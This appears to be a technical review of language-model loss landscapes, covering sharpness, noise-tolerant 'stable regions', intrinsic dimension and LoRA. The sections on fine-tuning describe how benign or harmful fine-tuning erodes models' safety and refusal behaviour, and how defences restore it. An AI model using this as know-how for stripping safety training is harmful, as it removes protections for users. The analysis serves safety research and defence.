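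Sharpness also limits the learning rate. On a quadratic loss, each gradient step multiplies the distance from the minimum along a Hessian eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the eigenvalue. If η exceeds 2/λ, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. Zhou and colleagues found that the top eigenvalues in their small language models were very high just after the first update and then fell steeply. They conclude that this is why pretraining has to start with a low learning rate and raise it gradually.

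The stable region is the set of weights around a model within which its benchmark scores stay nearly unchanged. It covers larger moves than sharpness, which describes the loss very close to the model, and it depends on the choice of benchmarks. Both are defined for a single model, whereas a basin is a set of trained solutions joined by linear paths without barriers. Papers often call the stable region a "basin" too. Two models can share a basin but lie outside each other's stable regions, for example when the maths score falls steadily along the line from one to the other.

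### The same function can be sharp or flat

Sharpness has a problem that Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017, in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*. Rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing the function it computes. The toy loss (ab − 1)², whose barriers also depended on scaling, shows how. At any solution with ab = 1, the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2b^2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

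The determinant of this matrix is 4a²b² − 4 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero, and its eigenvector points along the curve of perfect solutions. The other eigenvalue equals the sum of the diagonal, 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). Both points compute the same function, so they make the same predictions on new data, but the second is about 50 times as sharp. Moving 0.1 in the steepest direction raises the loss to about 0.02 from the first point and to about 1 from the second.

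Sharpness therefore can't by itself explain why one network generalises better than another, which is consistent with it being a poor predictor in the BERT runs. The same objection applies to stable regions. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged, but noise of a fixed size then does much more damage to the smaller outgoing weights. This makes it risky to compare the radius of the stable region between Llama and Mistral, though it is safe to compare two benchmarks on the same altered copies of one model, because both scores come from identical weights.

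### Adding random noise

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured stable regions in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model. To each weight they added a random number drawn from a normal distribution and multiplied by the same small scale α. They then ran four benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for maths, HumanEval for coding and AdvBench for refusing harmful requests.

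For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at 1 up to a noise scale of 0.001. The maths score stayed at 0.84 and the MMLU score at 0.76 up to 0.0015, but coding was more sensitive to noise. The lengths in this table are the noise scale multiplied by about 87,000, the square root of the number of weights.

| Noise per weight | Length of the noise | Coding score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 87 | 0.89 |
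| 0.002 | 175 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 262 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 349 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 436 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 524 | 0.00 |

The Mistral model had a much smaller stable region for safety than for general ability, while in Llama and Qwen the two were about equal. The region also varied with model size. Qwen2.5-0.5B had no flat floor, and its scores changed smoothly from the start. The 32-billion-weight version had a region nearly twice as large as the 7-billion one.

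Chen and colleagues plot only one random direction for each model, so they add a statistical test. They report with 99% confidence that, for Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, over 90% of random directions leave the safety score exactly unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01. If only 90% of directions left the score unchanged, the chance of drawing 51 such directions in a row would be below 0.5%, so 51 draws with no change in the score would be enough to support the claim.

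The noise scale is harder to accept. They report that the safety score is constant only up to 0.001 and that the coding score is zero by 0.006. They also give the range for this calculation as 0 to 0.003, not 0.01, when describing the test. The confidence statement covers only safety, so it doesn't strictly contradict the coding result, but the different safety figures can't all refer to the same scale. It is safer to assume that the floor is flat up to about 0.001.

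### The flat floor depends on the scoring

All four benchmarks mark each answer as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues used a benchmark based on likelihood instead, the floor disappeared and the curve was smooth. A right-or-wrong score changes only when another token becomes more probable than the correct one. If noise lowers the probability of the correct next token from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still ranks that token first, so its answer and score stay the same, but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51 nats.

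They use this to explain a disagreement with *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng and colleagues, 2024), which described a region of weights around an aligned model where the model stays safe. Peng and colleagues also found that general performance declined gradually as the weights moved, but they measured performance by likelihood.

Chen and colleagues argue that the floor is more than an effect of thresholds on individual tokens. They gave Qwen2.5-7B one harmful request and always took the most probable token, so that only the noise could change the reply. The altered copies worded their refusals differently, but all of them refused. This shows that the floor can persist when the text changes, but the evidence comes from a single prompt, and judging whether the model refused also applies a threshold, though a looser one. A model inside its stable region may still have changed its outputs,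 and its confidence may have shifted a good deal.

### Worst-case directions and fine-tuning directions

Besides testing random directions, Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, using gradient steps to raise the loss while keeping the length of the perturbation fixed. Every ability they tested had already collapsed at the smallest perturbation they plotted. So the weights can move far in most directions before the model loses these abilities, but only a short way in at least one.

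Fine-tuning should fall between these. To find out where, researchers took the weight changes from fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, stretched each to the length of the random noise, and measured the scores at points along it. The region towards Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official version for long documents, was about as wide as the region for random noise. The region towards a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, was narrower. Fine-tuning on harmful examples can remove safety behaviour after a far smaller weight change than these regions suggest.

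The stretching makes such plots easy to misread. Chen and colleagues report these actual distances:

| Models compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and its Alpaca version, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and its Alpaca version, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base and instruction-tuned | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and its long-document version | 152 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version distilled from DeepSeek | 359 |
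| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 |

An Alpaca weight change of 3.14 corresponds to about 0.00004 per weight, less than a tenth of the smallest change in the random-noise results, 0.0005. The rest of the curve shows what would happen if the weights kept moving in that direction for tens or hundreds of times the real distance. The long-document model's change, about 0.0017 per weight, is within the range of the noise results.

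Chen and colleagues estimate that the stable region has a radius of 251 and conclude that all common fine-tuning stays inside it, but their own table lists the distilled model at 359. They calculate the radius from a noise scale of 0.003 and 7.0 billion weights; with 7.6 billion, it would be 262. Even 251 is a high estimate, since the coding score has already dropped from 0.88 to 0.80 at that noise scale. The radius was also measured with random noise, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a non-random move of the same length.

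### Why random noise misleads

Take noise of 0.01 per weight in a model with 7.6 billion weights. Its length is 0.01 × √7,600,000,000, or about 872. Now pick any fixed direction, written as a vector u of length 1, and ask how far the noise ε moves the model along it. That distance is the sum of the products uᵢεᵢ. Its variance is

$$\sum_i u_i^2 \cdot 0.01^2 = 0.01^2,$$

because the squares of the uᵢ add up to 1. The noise typically moves the model by about 0.01 along u, even though the whole move has length 872. Nearly all of that length goes into other directions.

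Suppose safety depends on one such direction, u. A fine-tuning run that moves the weights by 3.14 in total, with 1% of that length along u, shifts them by 0.031 in that direction, about three times as far as the noise does. If the loss is quadratic along u, the fine-tuning run does about ten times as much damage as the noise, with a total weight change less than 1/250 as long.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. For a random move of length r in n dimensions, the expected rise in a quadratic loss is r²/2 times the average curvature over all n directions. If 1,000 directions out of 7.6 billion have curvature λ and the rest have none, a random move raises the loss on average only 1/7,600,000 as much as an equally long move within those 1,000 directions. It would have to be about 2,800 times as long to raise the loss by the same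 amount.

The gradient on new data contains no term that protects old abilities, and it is large precisely in the directions that change the model's outputs. This weakens a central premise of Chen and colleagues, who propose that random noise gives an upper bound on the harm from benign fine-tuning because fine-tuning is meant to improve the model.

Their own experiment with GPT-2, a small model of 127 million weights, points the same way when one compares equal distances. Noise of 0.01 per weight raised the loss on the original pretraining text from 3.05 to 3.13 nats. For fine-tuning on C4, another collection of web text, they list a loss of 4.90 at one hundredth of that distance. (A rise this large from similar text is odd, so that point may also lie beyond any sensible fine-tuned model.)

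The same experiment supports the weaker claim that models more robust to noise in their weights also forget less. Chen and colleagues pretrained a second copy of GPT-2 with fresh noise added to the weights at every step, so that training favoured a wide stable region. Fine-tuning on Alpaca then raised the loss on the original text by 0.40 nats for this copy and 0.55 for the ordinary one. As they acknowledge, it is still unknown whether the method works for models with billions of weights.

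They also derive a guarantee that holds for every direction, including the worst. Let S(θ) be the average score of a model after adding noise of scale σ to its weights, and let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. Then

$$S(\theta_{\text{tuned}}) \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(S(\theta_0)\big) - \frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_0\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

With S(θ₀) = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 at a distance of 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.004. The Alpaca run moved about 800 times as far. The guarantee is weak because it divides the distance by σ, the typical size of the noise along a single direction, rather than by the full length of the noise. None of the fine-tuned models in the paper's table is close enough to its starting point for the guarantee to apply.

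### Why safety might erode: curved training paths

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when nothing in the data is harmful. This is puzzling if safety depends on a few directions in weight space, because training on an unrelated task should move the weights very little along them. Springer and colleagues propose that training starts out harmlessly but then curves into these sensitive directions.

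They define safety as the average log-probability of ideal safe responses, and assume that the original model already gives exactly the ideal distribution of responses. The loss of safety is then the KL divergence between the old and new models on the safety prompts. For small weight changes this is ½ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the weight change and F is the Fisher information matrix, which here plays the part of the Hessian. They require three further conditions:

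- F has large eigenvalues in only a few directions.
- The fine-tuning gradient is at first almost perpendicular to those directions.
- The gradient turns towards those directions as the weights move.

A model with two weights shows how fine-tuning can reduce safety even when it doesn't initially move the weight that safety depends on. Let x be a weight that helps with the new task and s the weight on which safety depends, with both starting at zero. Let the fine-tuning loss be −x − 0.1xs and the safety loss 50s². At the start, the slope of the fine-tuning loss in s is zero, so only x moves. As x grows, the slope in s becomes −0.1x, so s starts to move too. After a short training time t, x is about t and s is about 0.05t². The safety loss is then about 0.125t⁴, so doubling the training time makes it about 16 times as large.

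They prove that under these conditions the safety loss grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time during some initial period, and they present this as an explanation for sudden safety failures. The degradation is inevitable only where the conditions hold, and the theorem describes smooth gradient descent for a short time, not the noisy, rescaled steps of real optimisers, so calling it structurally inevitable, as they do, is too strong. The original model also has to be perfectly safe by its own standard, though they state that weaker assumptions are enough.

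Their main experiments test only part of the mechanism. They estimated F from 100 safe completions and found that a few eigenvalues dominate. This is partly because a matrix formed from 100 gradients has rank at most 100, however many dimensions it covers. They did not measure how strongly the gradient turns, which would take a lot of computation, and their main experiments do not test for fourth-power growth.

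They also fine-tuned two small models and had Gemini-2.5-Flash rate their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The datasets below contain ordinary dialogue summaries, instructions and maths problems.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
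| 100 Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 GSM8K problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

The paper reports that all fine-tuning raised harmfulness, but two of its LoRA results for Llama show no rise. Fine-tuning on the same 100 maths problems raised Qwen's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.63 but left Llama's unchanged, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

To predict the harm, Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score, which is essentially ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the actual weight change. With full fine-tuning, the score separated the most damaging datasets from the ordinary ones, with one exception, but with LoRA it did not clearly track harm. A high score would show that the weights ended up displaced in sensitive directions, but not whether they got there by the curved path the theory describes. Because the formula uses the weight change, the score can only be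 calculated after fine-tuning, although Springer and colleagues recommend it as a check that needs only the fine-tuning data and F.

### Why safety might persist: a landscape that keeps its shape

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*. They argue that fine-tuning leaves the loss landscape for harmful content largely intact and that safety behaviours are "not erased but shifted" to less influential parts of weight space.

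Their first piece of evidence is that each model's losses on 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning were correlated, with coefficients between 0.77 and 0.995 across six models. On general and task-specific data, the coefficients ranged from −0.06 to 0.55. For Llama-3 8B, they also measured the loss over a grid of altered weights. The pattern of curvature differed between the original and fine-tuned models by 1.46% on harmful content and by 20.37% on general data.

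However, a correlation can't detect a uniform shift. If the losses on three harmful texts fall from 8, 9 and 10 to 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 even though every text has become far more likely. The curvature measure has a similar limitation, because it is also a correlation and doesn't depend on the overall level of the loss. Bach and colleagues describe the dataset as instructions, so the loss may reflect how predictable the requests are rather than how willing the model is to comply.

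Fine-tuning three models with LoRA on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and responses, changed their behaviour, as measured by the percentage of harmful responses to 382 AdvBench prompts. SaLoRA and Safe LoRA are earlier defences that use fixed projections to limit the effect of fine-tuning on safety.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Plain LoRA | SaLoRA | Safe LoRA | Restoration method |
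|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 8.1% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 3.4% | not reported | 1.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last column is their own method, which starts from the fine-tuned model and raises its loss on harmful examples while trying to preserve the new task. The weight change is

$$\Delta = H_{\text{retain}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}},$$

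where L_forget is the loss on harmful examples and H_retain is mainly the Hessian of the loss on the new task. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) and the new task has curvature 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Moving by (1, 1) would raise the task loss by 50.5. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian shrinks the first component and gives (0.01, 1), which raises it by only about 0.5.

The method worked well, though it raised loss on the fine-tuning task by 0.1 to 0.2 nats. It also improved Qwen2.5-7B's score on VISAGE, Peng and colleagues' measure of how much random weight change a model's safety withstands. The model scored 56.1, compared with 21.1 after plain LoRA. Because the method trains against harmful examples, it may have taught the model to refuse afresh rather than recovered its old safety behaviour. A useful control would be to apply the same procedure to a model that never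 had safety training.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Both groups find that ordinary fine-tuning can make models produce more harmful responses, and they disagree less than they seem to. In the two-weight example, moving s from 0 to 0.2 raises the safety loss 50s² by 2 nats, even though the loss has the same curvature everywhere. The similar curvature that Bach and colleagues measured is therefore compatible with the damage that Springer and colleagues predict. Their interpretations do conflict. Bach and colleagues hold that fine-tuning mostly leaves safety-relevant regions undisturbed, while Springer and colleagues hold that it systematically moves the model along the directions where safety is most fragile.

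They also disagree about defences. Springer and colleagues argue that a fixed projection gives only temporary protection, because both the gradient and the sensitive directions rotate during training. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, fixed projections worked fairly well, cutting the harmful response rate from 21–26% to 0–11%. Those runs made only one pass through the data, so the projections could still fail in longer training. To settle the question, someone would have to record at each step how far the weights have moved along the sensitive directions, with and without a projection, and check whether that distance grows with the square of training time.

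## Intrinsic dimension and how it is measured

A model's abilities can survive large changes to its weights in most directions, so many different weight vectors must be nearly equally good. A search confined to a small, randomly chosen part of weight space might therefore still find a good solution. Intrinsic dimension measures how small that part can be. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced the measure for networks trained from scratch, and *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied it to pretrained models.

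### Counting constraints

Li and colleagues start with a toy problem that has 1,000 weights. The first hundred must sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on, up to 10 for the last hundred. These are ten requirements, so the weights can move from any perfect solution in 990 independent directions and still meet all ten. The intrinsic dimension is the total number of weights minus the dimension of the solution set, so here it is 1,000 − 990 = 10.

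A random search can recover this number because the dimensions of two flat sets determine whether they typically intersect. In three dimensions, a random line almost surely crosses a given plane but misses a given line. In D dimensions, a random flat subspace of dimension d almost surely meets a flat solution set of dimension s when d + s is at least D.

Suppose three weights must sum to 1. Training starts at (0, 0, 0) and can only move along the random direction (1, 2, −1). The entries of that direction sum to 2, so half a step leads to (0.5, 1, −0.5), which is a solution. Training a single number, the distance along the line, was therefore enough to solve for all three weights. If the first two weights also had to be equal, the line would contain no solution, because they are equal only at the starting point, where the sum is 0.

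### Training in a random subspace

The solution sets of real networks are curved and unknown, so Li and colleagues estimate the number by training. They write the weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P\,\theta_d,$$

where θ₀ is the starting point and P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns, each column scaled to length 1. Both stay frozen. Only the d coordinates in θ_d receive training, and they start at zero, so the network starts at θ₀. Each coordinate moves all D weights at once, in fixed random proportions. The gradient for the coordinates is Pᵀ∇L(θ), the part of the ordinary gradient that lies along the d random directions.

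Researchers repeat the training with increasing d until the network reaches 90% of the performance of full training, and call the smallest such d d90. Li and colleagues also tried requiring 100%, but the resulting d varied widely. It could be nearly as high as D when the fully trained model was very well tuned, and could drop sharply when restricting training to a subspace happened to reduce overfitting.

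| Task | Network | Weights | d90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST digits | LeNet (convolutional) | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, pixels shuffled | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST, pixels shuffled | LeNet | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| MNIST, random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 |

The shuffled-pixel results show that d90 belongs to a network and a task together. LeNet's design exploits the fact that neighbouring pixels are related. Applying one fixed shuffle to every image destroys that advantage, and its d90 rises almost fivefold. The fully connected network treats all pixel orders alike, so its d90 stays the same. With random labels there is no rule to learn, and memorising 50,000 of them took 3.8 coordinates per label. (For that row, the 90% refers to training accuracy, because nothing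 can predict random labels on new images.)

### Making the projection affordable

For a large model, the matrix P is difficult to store. RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million weights, so at d = 1,000 a dense P has about 355 billion entries. At four bytes each, they take up about 1.42 terabytes.

The Fastfood transform produces nearly the same effect without ever building the matrix. It replaces P with a product of simple steps:

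$$M = HG\Pi HB.$$

From right to left, B flips the signs of randomly chosen coordinates, H mixes all the coordinates, Π shuffles the results, G multiplies each by a random number from a normal distribution, and H mixes them again. H is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1. The 2 × 2 Hadamard matrix turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), and larger ones repeat this on pairs. Mixing 1,024 numbers this way takes ten rounds of 1,024 additions or subtractions, or about 10,000 operations, while multiplying by an ordinary matrix would take about a million.

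One such product yields 1,024 outputs, so the program stacks independent copies until every weight has a value. The lists that define B, Π and G need about one entry per weight, or at most 1.42 gigabytes per list for RoBERTa-Large. For a network of 60 million weights with d equal to 1% of that number, Li and colleagues measured 0.8 seconds for one forward and backward pass through Fastfood. They estimated that a dense matrix, which did not fit in memory, would take over an hour.

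Aghajanyan and colleagues used Fastfood for all their measurements and added a variant that takes account of layers. For a model with m layers, m of the d coordinates become multipliers λ, one per layer:

$$\theta_i = \theta_{0,i} + \lambda_i\,\big[P(\theta_{d-m})\big]_i,$$

where i is the layer. In a 24-layer model with d = 207, this leaves 183 coordinates that all layers share and 24 that set how strongly each layer responds to them. Training can then concentrate the change in the layers that matter for the task. Because the multipliers multiply the shared coordinates, the reachable weights form a curved surface, and the rule for flat sets is only a guide to this version.

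### Fine-tuning with a few hundred coordinates

Aghajanyan and colleagues measured d90 for BERT and RoBERTa, each at two sizes, on two tasks. These were MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 training examples, and QQP, the Quora question task, with about 363,000. For each model and task, they did 100 training runs with d between 10 and 10,000, trying four learning rates for each run. The subspace included the new classification head, so d is the total number of values that training could change.

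| Model | MRPC, layer-aware | QQP, layer-aware | MRPC, plain | QQP, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 | 1,861 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 | 2,493 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 | 1,000 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 | 322 | 774 |

The 207 coordinates RoBERTa-Large needed on MRPC amount to about one for every 1.7 million weights. Anyone who has the pretrained model and the random seed for the projection can rebuild the fine-tuned model from less than a kilobyte of data. QQP has about 100 times as many training examples as MRPC but needed less than four times as many coordinates.

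Small differences in the table mean little. Most of the values are about 16% apart (774, 896, 1,037, 1,200, 1,389), so they probably come from a fixed grid of tested dimensions. RoBERTa-Base's identical values on the two tasks may only mean that both fell in the same interval of that grid.

### Pretraining lowers d90

To see why these numbers are so low, Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured d90 on six tasks every 10,000 steps. d90 fell steadily on all six, although pretraining never used the tasks' data. Harder tasks had higher values throughout. They conclude that the model learns a way to compress language tasks during pretraining, so a few numbers are enough to specify a new task.

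The target was 90% of what full fine-tuning achieved from the same checkpoint. As pretraining improved that result, the target rose, which should have increased d90. Since d90 fell anyway, the rising target can't explain the trend.

Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, found a similar effect with a fixed target. They trained small image classifiers normally for up to 16 steps before restricting them to a random subspace. The more steps of ordinary training, the fewer dimensions the network then needed to reach a given high accuracy. Their explanation is geometric. The smallest dimension at which training usually succeeds is approximately

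$$d^* \approx D - w^2,$$

where w, the Gaussian width, measures how large the low-loss region looks from the starting point. (Formally, one projects the region onto a unit sphere around that point and averages its extent over random directions.) The square of w plays the part of the solution set's dimension s in the toy problem. A region looks larger from close by, so a better starting point lowers d*. A lower target loss shrinks the region and raises it.

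### Does d90 fall with model size?

Across Li and colleagues' 20 fully connected MNIST networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but d90 varied by a factor of only 1.33, so the extra weights mostly added redundant solutions.

Aghajanyan and colleagues report that d90 is lower in larger pretrained models. They measured it on MRPC for public models from eight families, including BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and XLNet, and found the same trend on other datasets. These families differ in training data, objective and length of pretraining, and the newer models are often both larger and better trained. Aghajanyan and colleagues accept that the right experiment would vary only size, but they lacked the resources to run it. In their abstract, they nevertheless write that the trend holds "after a fixed number of pre-training updates", although they did not keep that number fixed in this comparison.

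Pretraining can outweigh size. With the layer-aware method, the smaller RoBERTa-Base needed fewer coordinates than BERT-Large on both tasks. Comparing sizes within each family is fairer, since the two models share most of their training recipe. The large model had a lower d90 than the base model in seven of eight such comparisons. The exception is BERT on MRPC, where the plain value rose from 1,861 to 2,493 even though the layer-aware value fell from 1,608 to 1,037. This is decent evidence for a size effect in these two families, but it covers only two sizes in each.

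### The generalisation bound

A low d90 might also help explain why a model with hundreds of millions of weights can learn from a few thousand examples without simply memorising them. Aghajanyan and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{training error} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\right),$$

where m is now the number of training examples. The number of weights D does not appear.

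The argument rests on counting the models that training could produce. If the computer stores each of the d coordinates as one of r values, there are at most rᵈ models. Any single model is unlikely to do much better on m random examples than on new data, and if there are few enough models, probably none of them will. The standard result for a finite set of models limits this gap in performance to roughly √(d ln r / 2m).

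With 16-bit coordinates, each coordinate can take r = 65,536 values. For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, d = 207 coordinates and m = 3,700 training examples give a generalisation gap of up to 56 percentage points, which is useless as a guarantee for a yes/no task. For QQP, 774 coordinates and 363,000 examples give a gap of up to 11 points, which is small enough to rule out pure memorisation. The bound can therefore be informative, but whether it is depends on the constants hidden in the O notation.

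The bound also assumes that the projection and the pretrained weights do not depend on the task's training examples, and that those examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the new data. Most importantly, it covers only models trained inside the subspace. Ordinary fine-tuning can move all the weights freely, and Aghajanyan and colleagues say no one has proven that it stays in anything like a low-dimensional subspace.

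They also found that lower d90 correlated with higher test accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test performance. But those measurements come from successive checkpoints of their pretraining run, so longer pretraining could have improved all three without any of them causing the others.

### An upper bound that depends on the experiment

A successful run proves that its random subspace contains a good enough solution, but a run can also fail because the optimiser missed a solution that was there. Measured values are therefore upper bounds, and Aghajanyan and colleagues think the true values are much lower.

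The subspace also has to be random, or at least chosen without knowing the fine-tuned weights. Otherwise one dimension would always be enough, because the straight line from the pretrained weights to a fully fine-tuned model contains that model.

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) strictly defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the solution set with probability one. Under this definition, a bounded solution set has an intrinsic dimension equal to the full number of weights, because lower-dimensional planes sometimes miss it, just as a random line on a sheet of paper can miss a small disc. The paper suggests allowing a small probability of failure or counting near-solutions as solutions, and notes that Li and colleagues' performance threshold already does something like counting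 near-solutions. A usable measure therefore needs some tolerance, and the measured dimension depends on the tolerance chosen.

The type of projection also matters. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) compared Gaussian projections with structured Hadamard ones, both applied layer by layer. They recorded the dimension at which half of the runs reached a target training loss.

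| Network and data | Gaussian | Hadamard |
|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 939 | 1,195 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 6,144 | 3,072 |

Neither type was better on both tasks, so a constant factor can't correct for the choice. In simulated quadratic landscapes, Cheng and colleagues also kept the curvature and the distance to the solution fixed and changed only the solution's direction. This changed the required dimension by a factor of up to 37. Solutions along steep directions are harder for a random subspace to reach.

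Li and colleagues found that the Adam optimiser generally gave higher values of d90 than plain gradient descent because it trained better full models, which raised the 90% target.

### How much of the gain d90 requires

On MRPC, a model can reach 90% of full performance and still make twice as many errors as a fully fine-tuned one. Hu and colleagues list an accuracy of 90.9% for fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, so the 90% target is 0.9 × 90.9 = 81.8%. A model that just meets this target has an error rate of 18.2%, compared with 9.1% for full fine-tuning.

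Part of that accuracy also requires no learning. Roughly 68% of MRPC's sentence pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "yes" scores about 68%. If A is the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned model and g is the score from always giving the most common answer, the share of the improvement over guessing that d90 requires is

$$\frac{0.9A-g}{A-g} = \frac{81.8-68}{90.9-68} \approx 0.60.$$

The 207 coordinates therefore recover about 60% of full fine-tuning's improvement over always guessing the majority class (63% if the majority rate is 66%, 57% if it is 70%). That is still striking for so few coordinates, but it is much less than 90%.

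The same rule is stricter on other tasks. MNLI has three about equally common answers, and fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large scores 90.2%, so d90 requires about 84% of the gain over guessing. Differences in d90 between MRPC and MNLI therefore reflect both the difficulty of the tasks and the strictness of the target. On MRPC, if a model's accuracy after full fine-tuning is below about 75.6%, always giving the most common answer already meets the target, so the model would get a very low d90 because it is weak.

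Li and colleagues' results show how much the measured dimension can depend on the accuracy target. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer residual network needed 1,000 to 2,000 coordinates to reach 90% of LeNet's accuracy, but 20,000 to 50,000 to reach 90% of its own accuracy, which was much higher. Among fully connected networks of different sizes, d90 varied by a factor of 5 when each network had its own target, but only by a factor of 1.5 when all had to reach 50% accuracy. Reporting the whole curve of performance against d, together with the score from guessing, would be more informative.

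### From intrinsic dimension to low rank

Hu and colleagues cite both papers as the inspiration for LoRA. They reasoned that if fine-tuning has a low intrinsic dimension, the change to each weight matrix might also have a low "intrinsic rank". They present this as a hypothesis. It doesn't follow from the earlier result, because dimension counts how many numbers one can choose independently, while rank describes the structure of the resulting matrix.

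Take a layer with a 2 × 2 weight matrix and allow changes of the form

$$c\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Only one number, c, is trainable, but every nonzero change to the 2×2 matrix has rank 2, the maximum. If every rank-1 change is allowed instead, three of the four entries can vary freely, because the only constraint is that the product of the diagonal entries equals the product of the other two. The first family of changes therefore has a lower dimension than the second but a higher rank.

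For a full-size 4096 × 4096 matrix, too, a single random direction almost surely has rank 4,096, whereas the set of rank-1 changes to that matrix has 8,191 degrees of freedom. The 207 coordinates for RoBERTa-Large therefore generally produce full-rank weight changes. LoRA's rank-1 changes also don't form a flat subspace, because the sum of two of them usually has rank 2.

A low d90 does make LoRA's success less surprising. It implies that good-enough solutions occupy a very large part of weight space, so other restricted sets of changes have a fair chance of including one, especially if they are much larger than the random subspace. For RoBERTa-Large, Hu and colleagues trained 800,000 parameters, nearly 4,000 times the d90 on MRPC, and matched full fine-tuning's accuracy of 90.9% on that task. On GPT-3, whose weight matrices can have a rank of up to 12,288, they report that updates of rank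 one or two were enough. These experiments are the evidence for the low-rank hypothesis, which the intrinsic-dimension result only made plausible.

In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) define intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of LoRA parameters that reaches a given training accuracy. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a Google language model, on grade-school maths problems with 14 styles of written solution. They set the same accuracy target for every style so that the parameter counts were comparable. Writing a program and running it needed 1.49 million parameters, while answering with no reasoning needed 5.2 billion.

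The second figure is higher than the number of weights in the model because two full-rank LoRA factors together have more entries than the matrix they change. It is a count of trainable parameters, not a dimension in Li and colleagues' sense, so it isn't comparable with the 207 for RoBERTa-Large. The counts ranked the styles well, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between a lower count and higher test accuracy. Some of that agreement is expected, since a style that gives lower accuracy at every adapter size will also need a larger adapter to reach the common target.

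## What it means that a few parameters suffice

In Prasad and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, a grade-school maths benchmark, every solution style needed more than a million trained parameters. Morris and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the same benchmark from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each.

### From LoRA to 13 numbers

LoRA can't get this small because, even at rank 1, it trains a whole column and a whole row for each matrix. An earlier method called LoRA-XS avoids this by reusing directions that the pretrained matrix already has. One can write any matrix W as UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The columns of V are input directions at right angles to each other, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ lists how strongly W amplifies each one. LoRA-XS keeps the r most amplified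 directions, freezes them, and trains only a small matrix R with r rows and r columns:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma R V^{\top}.$$

This takes r² numbers per matrix, however wide the matrix is. Morris and colleagues' own method, TinyLoRA, goes further by building R out of fixed random matrices P₁ to P_u:

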